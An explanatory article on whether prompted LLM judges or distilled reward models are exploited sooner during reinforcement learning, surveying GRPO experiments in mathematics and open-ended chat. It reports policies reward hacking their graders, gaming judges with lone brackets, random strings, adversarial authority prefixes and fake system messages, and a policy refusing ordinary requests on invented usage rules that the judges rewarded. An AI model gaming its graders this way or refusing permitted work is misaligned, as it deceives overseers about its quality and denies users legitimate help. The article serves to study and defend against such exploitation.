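# Whether prompted judges or distilled reward models are exploited faster under optimization

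## What are prompted judges and distilled reward models, and why might one be exploited first?

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be an answer key or a set of tests. Summaries and advice have no answer key, so people long provided the scores, but human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Developers therefore often use a second language model as the grader.

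A language model can score answers in two ways. Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to grade each answer during training, in which case it is called a prompted judge. Or they can collect that model's preferences beforehand and train a separate, often smaller model on them to do the scoring, which is called a distilled reward model. Both make mistakes, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. Developers want to know which of the two is exploited sooner, and how badly.

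### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts, the policy generates several outputs for each, the grader scores every output, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's weights. A run repeats this hundreds of times. The score, or training reward, is the algorithm's only information about an output's quality, so a wrong answer with a high score changes the policy just as a right answer with the same score would.

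Most recent experiments on exploited graders use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and the grader scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that output's probability. If a grader gives four of eight solutions a 1 and the other four a 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted solution has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. If the grader accepted only one of the eight, that solution would have a larger advantage.

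GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can move the policy, and it can also add a penalty that grows as the policy diverges from a reference copy of itself. Many experiments on exploitation leave the penalty out, so that how the policy changes depends on little besides the grader's scores.

### A judge that scores every output

Lee and colleagues called their version of the prompted judge direct RLAIF, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge was PaLM 2 XS, an "extra-small" Google model with general instruction training and no special training as a grader. For each summary that the policy wrote, the judge received the original Reddit post, the summary, and an instruction to rate the summary from 1 to 10. It wrote no assessment. The researchers read off the probability that it gave to each of the ten possible scores and took the weighted average:

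s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), with i running from 1 to 10

Here x is the post and y the summary. A judge that puts probability 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 gives an average of 7.1. The researchers then rescaled these averages to lie between −1 and 1. Averaging separates outputs that would all have received a plain 7, so the algorithm can exploit smaller differences in score, including those that come from the judge's errors.

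Other designs vary the question or the scoring. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) showed the judge a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and asked: "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The reward grows with the gap between the judge's scores for "Yes" and "No". In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind sampled the judge's verdict eight times for each output and averaged the votes, so an answer that wins six of the eight votes receives a reward of 0.75.

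### A reward model fitted to a judge's preferences

The distilled reward model is based on an older procedure in which people evaluated the outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes that procedure in three steps: collect human evaluations of model outputs, fit a reward model that imitates the evaluations, and optimise the policy against the reward model. A language model can replace the people in the first step without changing the other two.

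In the main pipeline of Lee and colleagues, a labelling model reads two candidate outputs for each prompt. In the summarisation experiments, it first writes out its reasons, and then the researchers take the probabilities it gives to the answers "1" and "2". They ask twice, reversing the order of the candidates the second time, and average the results. This is necessary because PaLM 2 XS favoured the same position both times in 56% of pairs.

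Next comes the reward model itself. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. The standard way to fit it rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that every output has a hidden strength r and that only the difference in strength decides how often one output beats another. In the notation of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability that a grader prefers output i to output j is

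P(i > j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model should give high probability to the preferences in the data, so the loss for one labelled pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

with y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the other one. If the model scores the preferred output 2 points higher, it gives the label a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A tie costs 0.69. If the model has the order wrong by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Lee and colleagues used soft labels, so a labelling model that was 60% sure of its choice taught the reward model to keep the two scores about 0.4 apart, the difference at which σ equals 0.6.

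The loss does not constrain absolute scores, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction. It also does not constrain scores for text unlike the text in the pairs, so the reward model's scores for such text are a by-product of how it fitted the pairs.

Once the reward model fits the labels well enough, the developers freeze it and use it as the grader in the training loop. Lee and colleagues remark that fitting a reward model to AI labels is a form of model distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The labelling model runs only before training, so developers can use a large one. For example, PaLM 2 L labelled the pairs for reward models built on PaLM 2 XS. A prompted judge has to read every output at every training step, and judges that reason at length need even more compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges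 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used four machines with eight processors each to train the policy and another four to run such a judge. On a fixed compute budget, the practical choice may well be between a small judge that grades directly and a reward model trained on the preferences of a much larger model.

### What is live about a live judge

Prompted judges and distilled reward models are both fixed functions from text to a number, apart from some random sampling, so an exploit that works at step 100 of training still works at step 200. Kenton and colleagues' judge received no updates during training, and neither did Wang's judges. If anyone updates a grader in mid-training, it is more likely to be the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data.

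The judge adapts only in how it reads each new output. It applies all of its general training, even to outputs unlike anything its developers anticipated. Fitting has narrowed the reward model to one task on one body of text.

Graders also differ in whether they write anything before giving a verdict. A generative grader does, and it may be a prompted model or a trained one. A discriminative grader is a trained model that outputs a score directly. A reasoning judge is a generative grader that reasons at length before its verdict. Researchers' terms don't reliably reflect these distinctions. Liu and colleagues call every grader in their study an LLM-judge, but the graders that supplied their training rewards were all distilled from the labels of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Their non-reasoning judges learned only its scores, from 0 to 9. Their reasoning judges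 also learned to reproduce its chain of thought, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to agree with its scores. Neither kind of judge was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Grader | Prompted or trained | Whose labels | Text before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, direct scoring | Prompted PaLM 2 XS | None | None |
| Lee and colleagues, reward model | Trained PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 L or PaLM 2 XS | None |
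| Wang | Prompted chat models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues, non-reasoning | Trained Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b | None |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning | Trained Qwen3, up to 8 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b | Long reasoning |

Only Lee and colleagues compare a prompted judge with a reward model distilled from the same model, and even their comparison is imperfect. The same model wrote down its reasons before stating a preference when it labelled data for the reward model, but not when it judged directly.

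### What counts as exploitation

Reward hacking means raising the training reward by way of the grader's errors, without a matching gain in quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a compact form. They write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Hacking is under way when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls. The formula describes judges that grade against written criteria, but it doesn't depend on how the grader was made, so it also applies to reward models, whose bias term contains different biases.

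Researchers normally can't observe an output's true quality directly. Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL in which they planted the bias themselves. A second judge adds a fixed bonus whenever an output shows a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the researchers can subtract the bonus afterwards. Other researchers need a gold measure, which is an independent measure of quality that nobody uses to train the policy. An answer key is the best kind, and a stronger judge is less reliable because it may miss the same flaws as the grader.

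With a gold measure in hand, researchers still choose different symptoms to track. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key as training goes on. A rising reward alone would not do as evidence, because the reward also rises when the policy really improves. Wang instead counts wrong answers that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, and no grader starts at zero. So Wang computes a fooled fraction that discounts the starting level:

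h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false positive rate before training. If a judge accepts 25% of wrong answers at the start and 75% later, the rate has risen by 0.50 out of a possible 0.75, so h = 0.67. A value of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer.

The discount makes graders comparable, but it can also make a bad grader look better than it is. A judge that accepts 55% of wrong answers at the start and 85% at the end has the same fooled fraction as the judge in the example, 0.67, even though it ends up accepting considerably more wrong answers. It helps to see both the fooled fraction and the final acceptance rate.

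### How soon and how deep

"Exploited faster" could mean that hacking begins sooner or that it has done more damage after a given time, and a grader can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Onset is the training step at which hacking passes a stated threshold, which differs between studies. Wang uses the first step at which h reaches 0.3, or alternatively 0.5, and holds there for two consecutive measuring windows. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tracks individual tricks. It records an onset when the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong, use a given trick and are accepted by the judge is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. In CHERRL, the gap between biased and clean reward must pass one threshold while the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature passes another. Wang and colleagues try twelve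 pairs of thresholds and keep the most common result.

Plateau is the level at which hacking settles late in training, which Wang measures as the average of h over steps 101 to 150. One of Wang's pairings shows why onset is hard to interpret without the plateau. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed h = 0.3 at around step 49, but three of the four runs never reached 0.5. The plateau was about 0.37, so an onset defined at 0.5 mostly measures whether hacking reaches that level at all.

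There is a further complication in counting steps. A step in the experiments of Wang covers 64 outputs, while one in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues covers 256 at a third of the learning rate. "Step 50" means different amounts of pressure in the two. KL distance (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) offers a scale that belongs to the policy. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of

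ln( probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy )

and its unit is the nat. At 5 nats, a typical output has become e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as it was before training. Two runs at the same KL distance have moved equally far from where they began, however many steps each of them took. They may of course have moved in different directions.

In an invented example, judge A reaches h = 0.3 by step 20 and then stays near 0.35, while judge B is not exploited until step 90 and then climbs to 0.95. A developer who plans to stop at step 50 should choose B, and one who plans to run 300 steps should choose A. Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between how discoverable a bias is (how early the policy finds it) and how exploitable it is (how quickly the policy then amplifies it), and they trace the two to different causes.

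### The case for the distilled model failing first

The staleness argument is that the reward model's training data becomes outdated as the policy changes. In the typical set-up, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the reward model is trained on pairs sampled from the policy before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy's outputs resemble those pairs less and less, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. *DeepSeekMath* raises the same concern, that the old reward model may not be enough to supervise the current policy as training progresses.

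Extrapolation would do limited harm if the reward model's errors were balanced between too high and too low. But under optimisation, the policy writes more of the text that the reward model scores too high and stops writing the text it scores too low, so only the overestimates continue to matter. The policy therefore drifts toward text that the reward model overrates and away from the data that could have corrected it.

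A second argument is that the reward model makes more errors, because it inherits the labelling model's systematic mistakes and adds its own in fitting. Figures from Lee and colleagues give this some support. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, and the reward model fitted to its labels agreed 74.2% of the time. With the smallest labelling model, however, the order reverses. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people 62.7% of the time and its reward model 66.4%. The tests used different examples, so neither gap is exact. Still, a reward model can plausibly be more accurate than a noisy labelling model, because random errors, such as those caused by the order of the candidates, tend to cancel when it fits tens of thousands of labels at once. Systematic errors, which are the ones a policy can exploit, do not cancel.

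Human annotators preferred the summaries of the policy trained on direct scores, likely, according to Lee and colleagues, because direct scoring avoids both the loss in distillation and staleness. Their experiment could not separate the two effects.

If the argument is right, the reward model should work well at first, so the gold measure should rise before it falls. The onset of exploitation should depend more on KL distance than on the number of training steps. A penalty on KL distance should delay it, which is the purpose Lee and colleagues give for the penalty. The exploiting outputs should look odd, and the labelling model that supplied the preferences should reject them if shown them. Training the reward model on fresh pairs from the current policy should restore its accuracy for a while. A prompted judge with the labelling model's weights should take longer to exploit in all these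 conditions.

This last prediction assumes, without support from the argument, that the judge's own scores are reliable on unfamiliar text. A prompted judge was never fitted to the policy's outputs, so it cannot strictly go stale, but it can be wrong about them from the first step. The contrast with reward models is also less sharp in practice than in the typical set-up. Liu and colleagues deliberately fitted their graders to outputs of models other than the policy, so those graders were extrapolating at least a little before training changed the policy.

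### The case for the judge failing first

Prompted judges might instead be exploited first because the policy's output appears as text inside the judge's prompt, next to the developer's instructions, and the judge has been trained entirely to respond to text. The output can therefore include statements aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the answer is correct, the score it deserves, praise for its thoroughness or a reference to a rule that seems to settle the matter.

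Human graders have the same weakness. Casper and colleagues list it among the fundamental limits of training on human feedback, because a model can game evaluations by misleading people. Models trained this way can sound confident when they are wrong, and confidence can bring better ratings. A discriminative reward model is less exposed to this kind of manipulation because it isn't asked a question and has no instructions to override. It is trained on which texts won comparisons, so saying "this answer is correct" raises a text's score only if such claims were associated with winning in the training data, or if the reward model inherits a bias toward them from its underlying language model.

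In an example of persuasion from Liu and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse requests by citing usage policies it had made up, and to append an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, acting as prompted judges, gave these outputs high marks, but the training reward had come from a distilled reasoning judge. Distillation evidently does not remove the vulnerability to persuasion when the distilled model still reasons in words before reaching a verdict.

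Other failures of judges fit the argument less well than they may seem to. Lyu and colleagues studied judges that compare an answer with a reference solution, and found that some of these accept a lone "{" or the bare words "Thought process:" as correct. A curly bracket contains no claim or flattery, so accepting it looks more like a misfire on unfamiliar input, which is the sort of failure we would expect from reward models under the staleness argument.

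If judges are persuadable readers, exploitation should begin early, because the weakness exists at step 0 and the policy only has to find it. It should also begin at a small KL distance. If the starting policy opens one answer in a thousand with some winning phrase, a policy that opens every answer with it and is otherwise unchanged is at a KL distance of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The gold measure need not rise first. The exploiting outputs should contain recognisable appeals to a reader, and they should also work on other language models, perhaps including larger ones. A reward model distilled from the same judge should resist them, unless its training pairs contained such appeals and the judge was swayed by them when labelling.

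Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts with a simple experiment: take outputs that exploit a distilled reward model and have the model that supplied its labels score them. If that model scores them low, distillation introduced the error. If it also scores them high, the reward model learned the error from its labels, and switching to the prompted judge would not have helped.

Distilled reward models may often inherit faults from their judges. Wang observes that a judge which sees only a candidate answer "scores plausibility, not correctness", and many of the wrong answers that the judges in those experiments accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake in the arithmetic or the set-up. Such answers are not unfamiliar, and they persuade only by looking right. A judge that cannot catch the mistakes will mislabel the answers, and a reward model trained on those labels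 has no way to learn that the answers are wrong.

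## Which kind is exploited first in mathematics training?

Exploitation is easier to spot in mathematics than in summaries or advice because mathematics problems have answer keys. However, programs that compare answers with a key may reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 45° when the key is π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that widely used programs missed 14% of correct answers on average, although almost everything they accepted was correct. A language model that recognises equivalent expressions can recover many of the missed answers. Huang and colleagues used several models as graders and trained a policy against each.

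### A rule first, then a model

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters and no instruction training. The researchers trained it with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems. A Hugging Face program checked each answer first, and answers that passed earned the reward. The rest went to a grading model, which judged whether each was equivalent to the answer key it was given. In each iteration, the policy generated eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, for a total of 8,192 outputs.

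Checking an answer against a key is a much narrower task than judging a solution without one, so the results apply only loosely to judges that are given no reference answer.

Putting a rule-based check before the grading model probably delays hacking somewhat without preventing it. The rule rejects nearly every wrong answer, but every answer it rejects goes on to the grading model, so a policy can still use a trick that fools that model. The rule does help more correct answers get accepted. On DeepScaleR, the untrained judge recognised 77% of correct answers by itself and 97% with the rule's help. Under GRPO, a trick has less of an advantage when honest answers earn more reward. Suppose a policy solves half its problems and the grader accepts no ordinary wrong answers. The average reward is then about 0.39 without the rule and 0.48 with it, so a trick that works 45% of the time beats the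 first average but not the second. On problems the policy never solves, the trick increases reward with or without the rule.

### One policy, several graders

The prompted judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The "Distill" in its name means that DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of the larger R1 model, and is unrelated to grading.

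Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model for grading. They had GPT-4o label solutions to 1,000 problems. The small model wrote its own reasoning and verdicts on these solutions, and the researchers kept the judgements whose verdict matched GPT-4o's. They trained the model on about 20,000 such examples to produce R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

A different team, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), built xVerify-3B-Ia. In *xVerify*, they trained it to read a question, an output and an answer key, and to respond only with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Huang and colleagues also tried general-verifier, another 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned for grading. It reasons before giving its verdict.

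| Grader behind the rule | Training for grading | Text before the verdict | Best average score on six benchmarks | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 55.0 | No |
| Untrained 1.5B judge | None | Long reasoning | 57.3 | Not visibly |
| The same model, fine-tuned | GPT-4o labels | Long reasoning | 55.6 | Yes, from about iteration 450 |
| general-verifier | Fine-tuned by others | Reasoning | 57.0 | Not reported |
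| xVerify-3B-Ia | GPT-4o labels, partly checked by people | None | Not reported | No, up to step 550 |

GPT-4o was again the gold measure, grading the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. To find the onset of exploitation, the researchers looked for the point where the training reward started rising without a matching rise in GPT-4o's score, but they set no numerical threshold.

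The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close together with the untrained judge. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward surged around iteration 450, and both GPT-4o's score and the policy's benchmark accuracy later fell steeply. The 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect this collapse. The policy had produced about 3.7 million outputs by iteration 450, so exploitation came late compared with Wang's experiments.

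The xVerify run went 100 steps further, and its training reward was at most 0.0036 above GPT-4o's score at every reported checkpoint. The gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, slightly above the 20.4% of the policy trained with the untrained judge. Huang and colleagues report no other benchmark for this run, so there is no average to compare with the 57.3.

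GPT-4o is an imperfect gold measure because it also supplied most of the labels for xVerify and all of them for the fine-tuned judge. If a policy had learned to produce outputs that fool GPT-4o too, the gap would have stayed small. The rising AIME accuracy makes large-scale hidden hacking of xVerify unlikely. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on ordinary solutions, but that check did not include outputs from a policy optimized to fool it.

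The fine-tuned judge was also exploited on other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, hacking appeared by step 400, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule alone. On general science questions, hacking appeared after only about 200 steps, and the policy finished at 35.9% on a science benchmark, below its starting score of 36.4%. Only the DeepScaleR experiment included the untrained judge, however, so the evidence for that judge's advantage over the fine-tuned version comes from a single run of each. Lyu and colleagues later ran the same two judges on hard problems with three seeds each, and the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained judge in one.

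### More accurate and easier to fool

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the judge's grading of answers that the rule had rejected. Averaged over four datasets, precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 68% to 73%, and recall (the share of correct answers that the judge accepted) rose from 49% to 62%. When each version was combined with the rule on DeepScaleR, the results were nearly the same, with precision of 98.6% before fine-tuning and 98.3% after, and recall of 96.8% before and 97.3% after. A developer could not have predicted from these figures that one of the two versions would ruin a training run.

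The test could not have revealed this exploit, because its answers came from a model that was trying to solve the problems. The policy had learned to submit a lone "{" or a long string of random characters instead. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the submitted answer was "{". The fine-tuned judge reasoned that the submission was a set containing only 0.3, which it considered equivalent to the number, and concluded that it was correct.

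Huang and colleagues then tested the graders on 471 problems from DeepScaleR, replacing the answer to each with text from 13 families of tricks. One such trick, an adversarial prefix, is a claim of authority with no answer attached, such as "Based on my training data, this is definitely correct". The table gives the percentage of problems on which each grader accepted the trick.

| Trick | Untrained 1.5B judge | The same model, fine-tuned | general-verifier | xVerify-3B-Ia |
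|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefix | 21.7 | 35.0 | 22.1 | 0.2 |
| Fake system message | 1.7 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Explanation without an answer | 25.5 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 1.1 |
| Empty symbols, such as "{" | 23.6 | 29.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 20.8 | 10.6 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 13 families | 12.3 | 18.8 | 7.7 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning raised acceptance in 11 of the 13 families. It halved acceptance of random characters, one of the two exceptions, yet the policy used them against the fine-tuned judge and never visibly against the untrained one. The policy also didn't use claims of authority or fake system messages, the tricks that the fine-tuned judge accepted most often. Those choices don't fit the account of judges as persuadable readers.

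The small model already had the weakness before any fine-tuning, when it accepted empty symbols nearly a quarter of the time. The training examples were judgements of real solutions, so they did little to correct it. The labels were probably not at fault. GPT-4o, which supplied them, scored the policy lower when the exploits became dominant, so the policy was not exploiting a mistake that GPT-4o shared.

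Fine-tuning may not account for all of the increase, because the two versions received different prompts. The untrained judge's prompt contained only the key and the answer, with an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned judge's prompt also included the question and required a step-by-step explanation of the decision, but it lacked the instruction about nonsense. That instruction cannot have been very effective, since the untrained judge still accepted random characters on a fifth of the problems. Lyu and colleagues kept the two prompts in their later runs, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training either.

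It remains odd that the policy did not exploit the untrained judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to do so, and they warn against treating untrained judges as safe. But the same 7-billion-parameter policy was strong enough to find the fine-tuned judge's weakness. The table's rates for empty symbols may also be misleading, because they pool several characters and a policy needs only one that works. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the damage to training depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

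### Why did the discriminative grader hold?

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's robustness. The first is that a generative grader writes text before it decides, and a trick can steer that text, whereas a grader that gives its verdict immediately has no reasoning to steer. The second is that a grader trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers learns to ignore everything else about them, while one trained to write whole judgements has far more to imitate and may pick up accidental links between style and verdict.

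The case where the judge treated a bracket as a set fits the first explanation well, because the error arose in the judge's reasoning. The random characters fit it less well. In Huang and colleagues' example, the judge's reasoning only copied out the string, and the judge then marked it equivalent to the answer key without comparing the two.

Policies fooled Wang's prompted judges even though those judges answer at once, which suggests that written reasoning is not the main weakness. The comparison is unfair because those judges had no answer key. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined judges that see the key and return YES or NO, and found that trivial text also fooled these judges, including two models that other researchers had trained specifically to grade against a reference.

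The second explanation has a different counterexample. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) built VerifyRM, a discriminative grader that reads the question, the answer key and the solution and outputs a single number. They trained it with a binary classification loss, which should teach a grader to ignore irrelevant features. On a public test of graders, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.2% for xVerify-3B-Ia. They then froze VerifyRM and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against it with GRPO. At around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52%. By the end of training, the policy's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 54.9% to 38.9%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy also ended up far worse than it began.

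VerifyRM worked under harder conditions than xVerify. No rule-based check ran before it, and it scored on a continuous scale, which lets a policy gain from small errors. Although VerifyRM wrote no reasoning, had the answer key, and was more accurate than xVerify on static tests, the policy exploited it early.

Other discriminative graders have failed too. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, and developers sometimes combine the step scores into one reward for the whole. *VeriGate* (2026) did this, and the reward rose rapidly while the share of correct final answers hardly moved. The solutions that exploited the reward were tidy and verbose but wrong. Gupta and Joshi list another process reward model that policies exploited even though it had resisted gradient-based attacks. Process reward models grade steps rather than final answers, so they resemble xVerify less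 than VerifyRM does.

So neither explanation is enough by itself, although both may contribute. Size and model family don't explain xVerify's robustness either. The smallest version, xVerify-0.5B-I, is a fine-tuned Qwen model a third the size of the judge that failed, and it accepted the tricks only 0.1% of the time on average. Lyu and colleagues used it as the only source of reward, with no rule-based check before it, to train policies they had already taught to produce such tricks. None of the six runs ended in exploitation. This is stronger evidence of xVerify's robustness than Huang and colleagues' single run, at least for these known kinds of tricks and a small policy.

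### Whose labels did xVerify learn from?

The training data may be the better explanation. Chen and colleagues collected answers from 15 language models on 17 sets of questions, covering mathematics, multiple choice, short answers and classification. GPT-4o labelled every answer twice, using a different prompt each time and reasoning step by step. Human annotators then checked the harder mathematics problems and every answer whose two labels differed. They were instructed to mark an output as incorrect if it gave no final answer, or if it was irrelevant to the question and contained the right answer only by coincidence.

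Chen and colleagues then expanded their dataset by rewriting answers in mathematically equivalent forms and varying the sentences that state them with more than 1,000 patterns of wording, symbols and punctuation. A model trained on the resulting 43,204 examples has seen many correct and incorrect answers phrased the same way, so the phrasing should be of little use in predicting which answers are correct. VerifyRM's data were not varied in a comparable way. Hong and colleagues kept 58,700 solutions on which a rule and a prompted Qwen3-4B model agreed, which gives clean labels but discards difficult cases. The difference in data may explain the difference in training, but this is a guess because no one has trained the two designs on the same examples.

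xVerify is close to a distilled reward model in the respects that matter most for exploitation. A large model reasons about each example and supplies most of the labels. A much smaller model learns only the verdicts and stays fixed while the policy trains. The smaller model also kept nearly all of the large model's accuracy. On datasets that were new to it, xVerify-3B-Ia agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of answers, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o.

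But people corrected some of the labels, and xVerify judges one answer at a time against a key instead of learning from preferences between pairs. It also still reads an instruction and replies with a word, as a language model does. VerifyRM looks more like the usual reward model because it outputs a single number, and its labels also come partly from a prompted model. It is therefore the closest to a distilled reward model in these experiments, and a policy exploited it in the fewest steps.

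The staleness argument predicts such a failure, but it doesn't explain why xVerify did not fail. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify entirely on outputs of other models, and Huang and colleagues' policy changed a great deal over 550 steps. The answer key may have prevented a failure, because deciding whether two expressions are equal is much the same task throughout training, however the policy's writing changes. But a key doesn't guarantee protection, since VerifyRM had one too and still failed.

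### Labels and reasoning are separate changes

In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, replacing a prompted judge with a trained grader can involve two changes with opposite effects: training on labels and removing written reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge still reasoned after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels, but it became easier to fool, and the policy hacked it. xVerify also learned from GPT-4o's labels but writes no reasoning, and the policy did not hack it. Whether training appears to protect a grader therefore depends on which of these two is compared with the prompted judge.

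The results for general-verifier weaken the first half of this contrast. It is also a fine-tuned model that reasons before its verdict, and it accepted several of the tricks on about a fifth of the problems or more. Yet Huang and colleagues report no hacking of it on any of their three datasets, and on each one the policy scored higher with it than with the rule alone. The fine-tuned judge may therefore have failed more because of its 20,000 self-written examples than because of fine-tuning in general. The second half changes several things at once, since xVerify has a different base model, twice as many parameters, more varied data and some human labels.

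A cleaner experiment would start from one small model and one set of GPT-4o labels. Researchers would train one copy to reason before deciding and another to decide immediately. They would also prompt the untrained model in both ways, give all four graders the same instructions, and run several seeds of each. Huang and colleagues never tested the untrained model without reasoning, so their results don't show whether a prompted judge would be harder to exploit if it decided immediately.

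## Which kind is exploited first in writing and open-ended chat?

Stories, advice and everyday requests have no answer key, so researchers who study reward hacking on these tasks tend to use a second language model as the gold standard. The policy may learn to exploit that model's weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem in a long experiment on open-ended chat.

### One model as labeller and gold measure

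The gold measure was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that supplied the graders' labels. Liu and colleagues took requests and answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of varied preference data, and had gpt-oss-120b score the answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these examples. The discriminative graders had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges, which were also trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The judges' final round of reinforcement learning mainly reduced badly formatted verdicts.

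The discriminative graders are the nearest thing in this study to distilled reward models, though they imitate absolute scores and not preferences between pairs.

The three policies were instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained them with GRPO, without a KL penalty, for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 requests that were new to the graders. During training, the grader and gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

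### Discriminative graders failed at every size

Every policy trained against a discriminative grader severely hacked it. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies peaked and then fell. With larger graders, those scores peaked higher and fell later, but the 14-billion-parameter grader was hacked too. Liu and colleagues set no threshold for when hacking begins, so their curves show how the graders rank but not the step at which hacking began for each.

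In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b was both the labeller and the gold measure. It gave low scores to outputs that its distilled graders scored highly, so the graders had acquired their errors in distillation. A prompted gpt-oss-120b would have rejected those outputs. The gold score also rose before it fell, which fits the staleness argument's prediction that a distilled reward model works well at first.

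Results with KL penalties fit that argument less well. If hacking depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, a KL penalty should reduce it. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter grader with four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and saw similar hacking at every weight. This doesn't refute the argument, because a policy will still move far from its starting point if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. But developers can't count on the penalty to protect a distilled grader.

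### When the policy fools the gold measure

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with the training reward, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Based on these scores alone, the policies do not appear to be exploiting the judges.

The researchers then read more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it got its high scores by consistently refusing requests on the basis of made-up rules. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused to write it, and gpt-oss-120b judged the refusal correct and gave it a 9.

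The division of a grader's score into true quality, bias and noise explains how this can happen. A distilled grader's bias has a part copied from the labelling model and a part added in fitting. Leaving out the noise:

training reward = quality + copied bias + added bias

gold measure = quality + copied bias

The two models' scores differ only by the added bias, so a policy that exploits it opens a gap that researchers can see. Exploiting the copied bias raises both scores together. Suppose both models give an honest answer the 5 it deserves, but give a 9 to a refusal with an invented excuse that deserves a 0. A policy that switches from answering to refusing gains 4 points on both measures while its true quality drops by 5.

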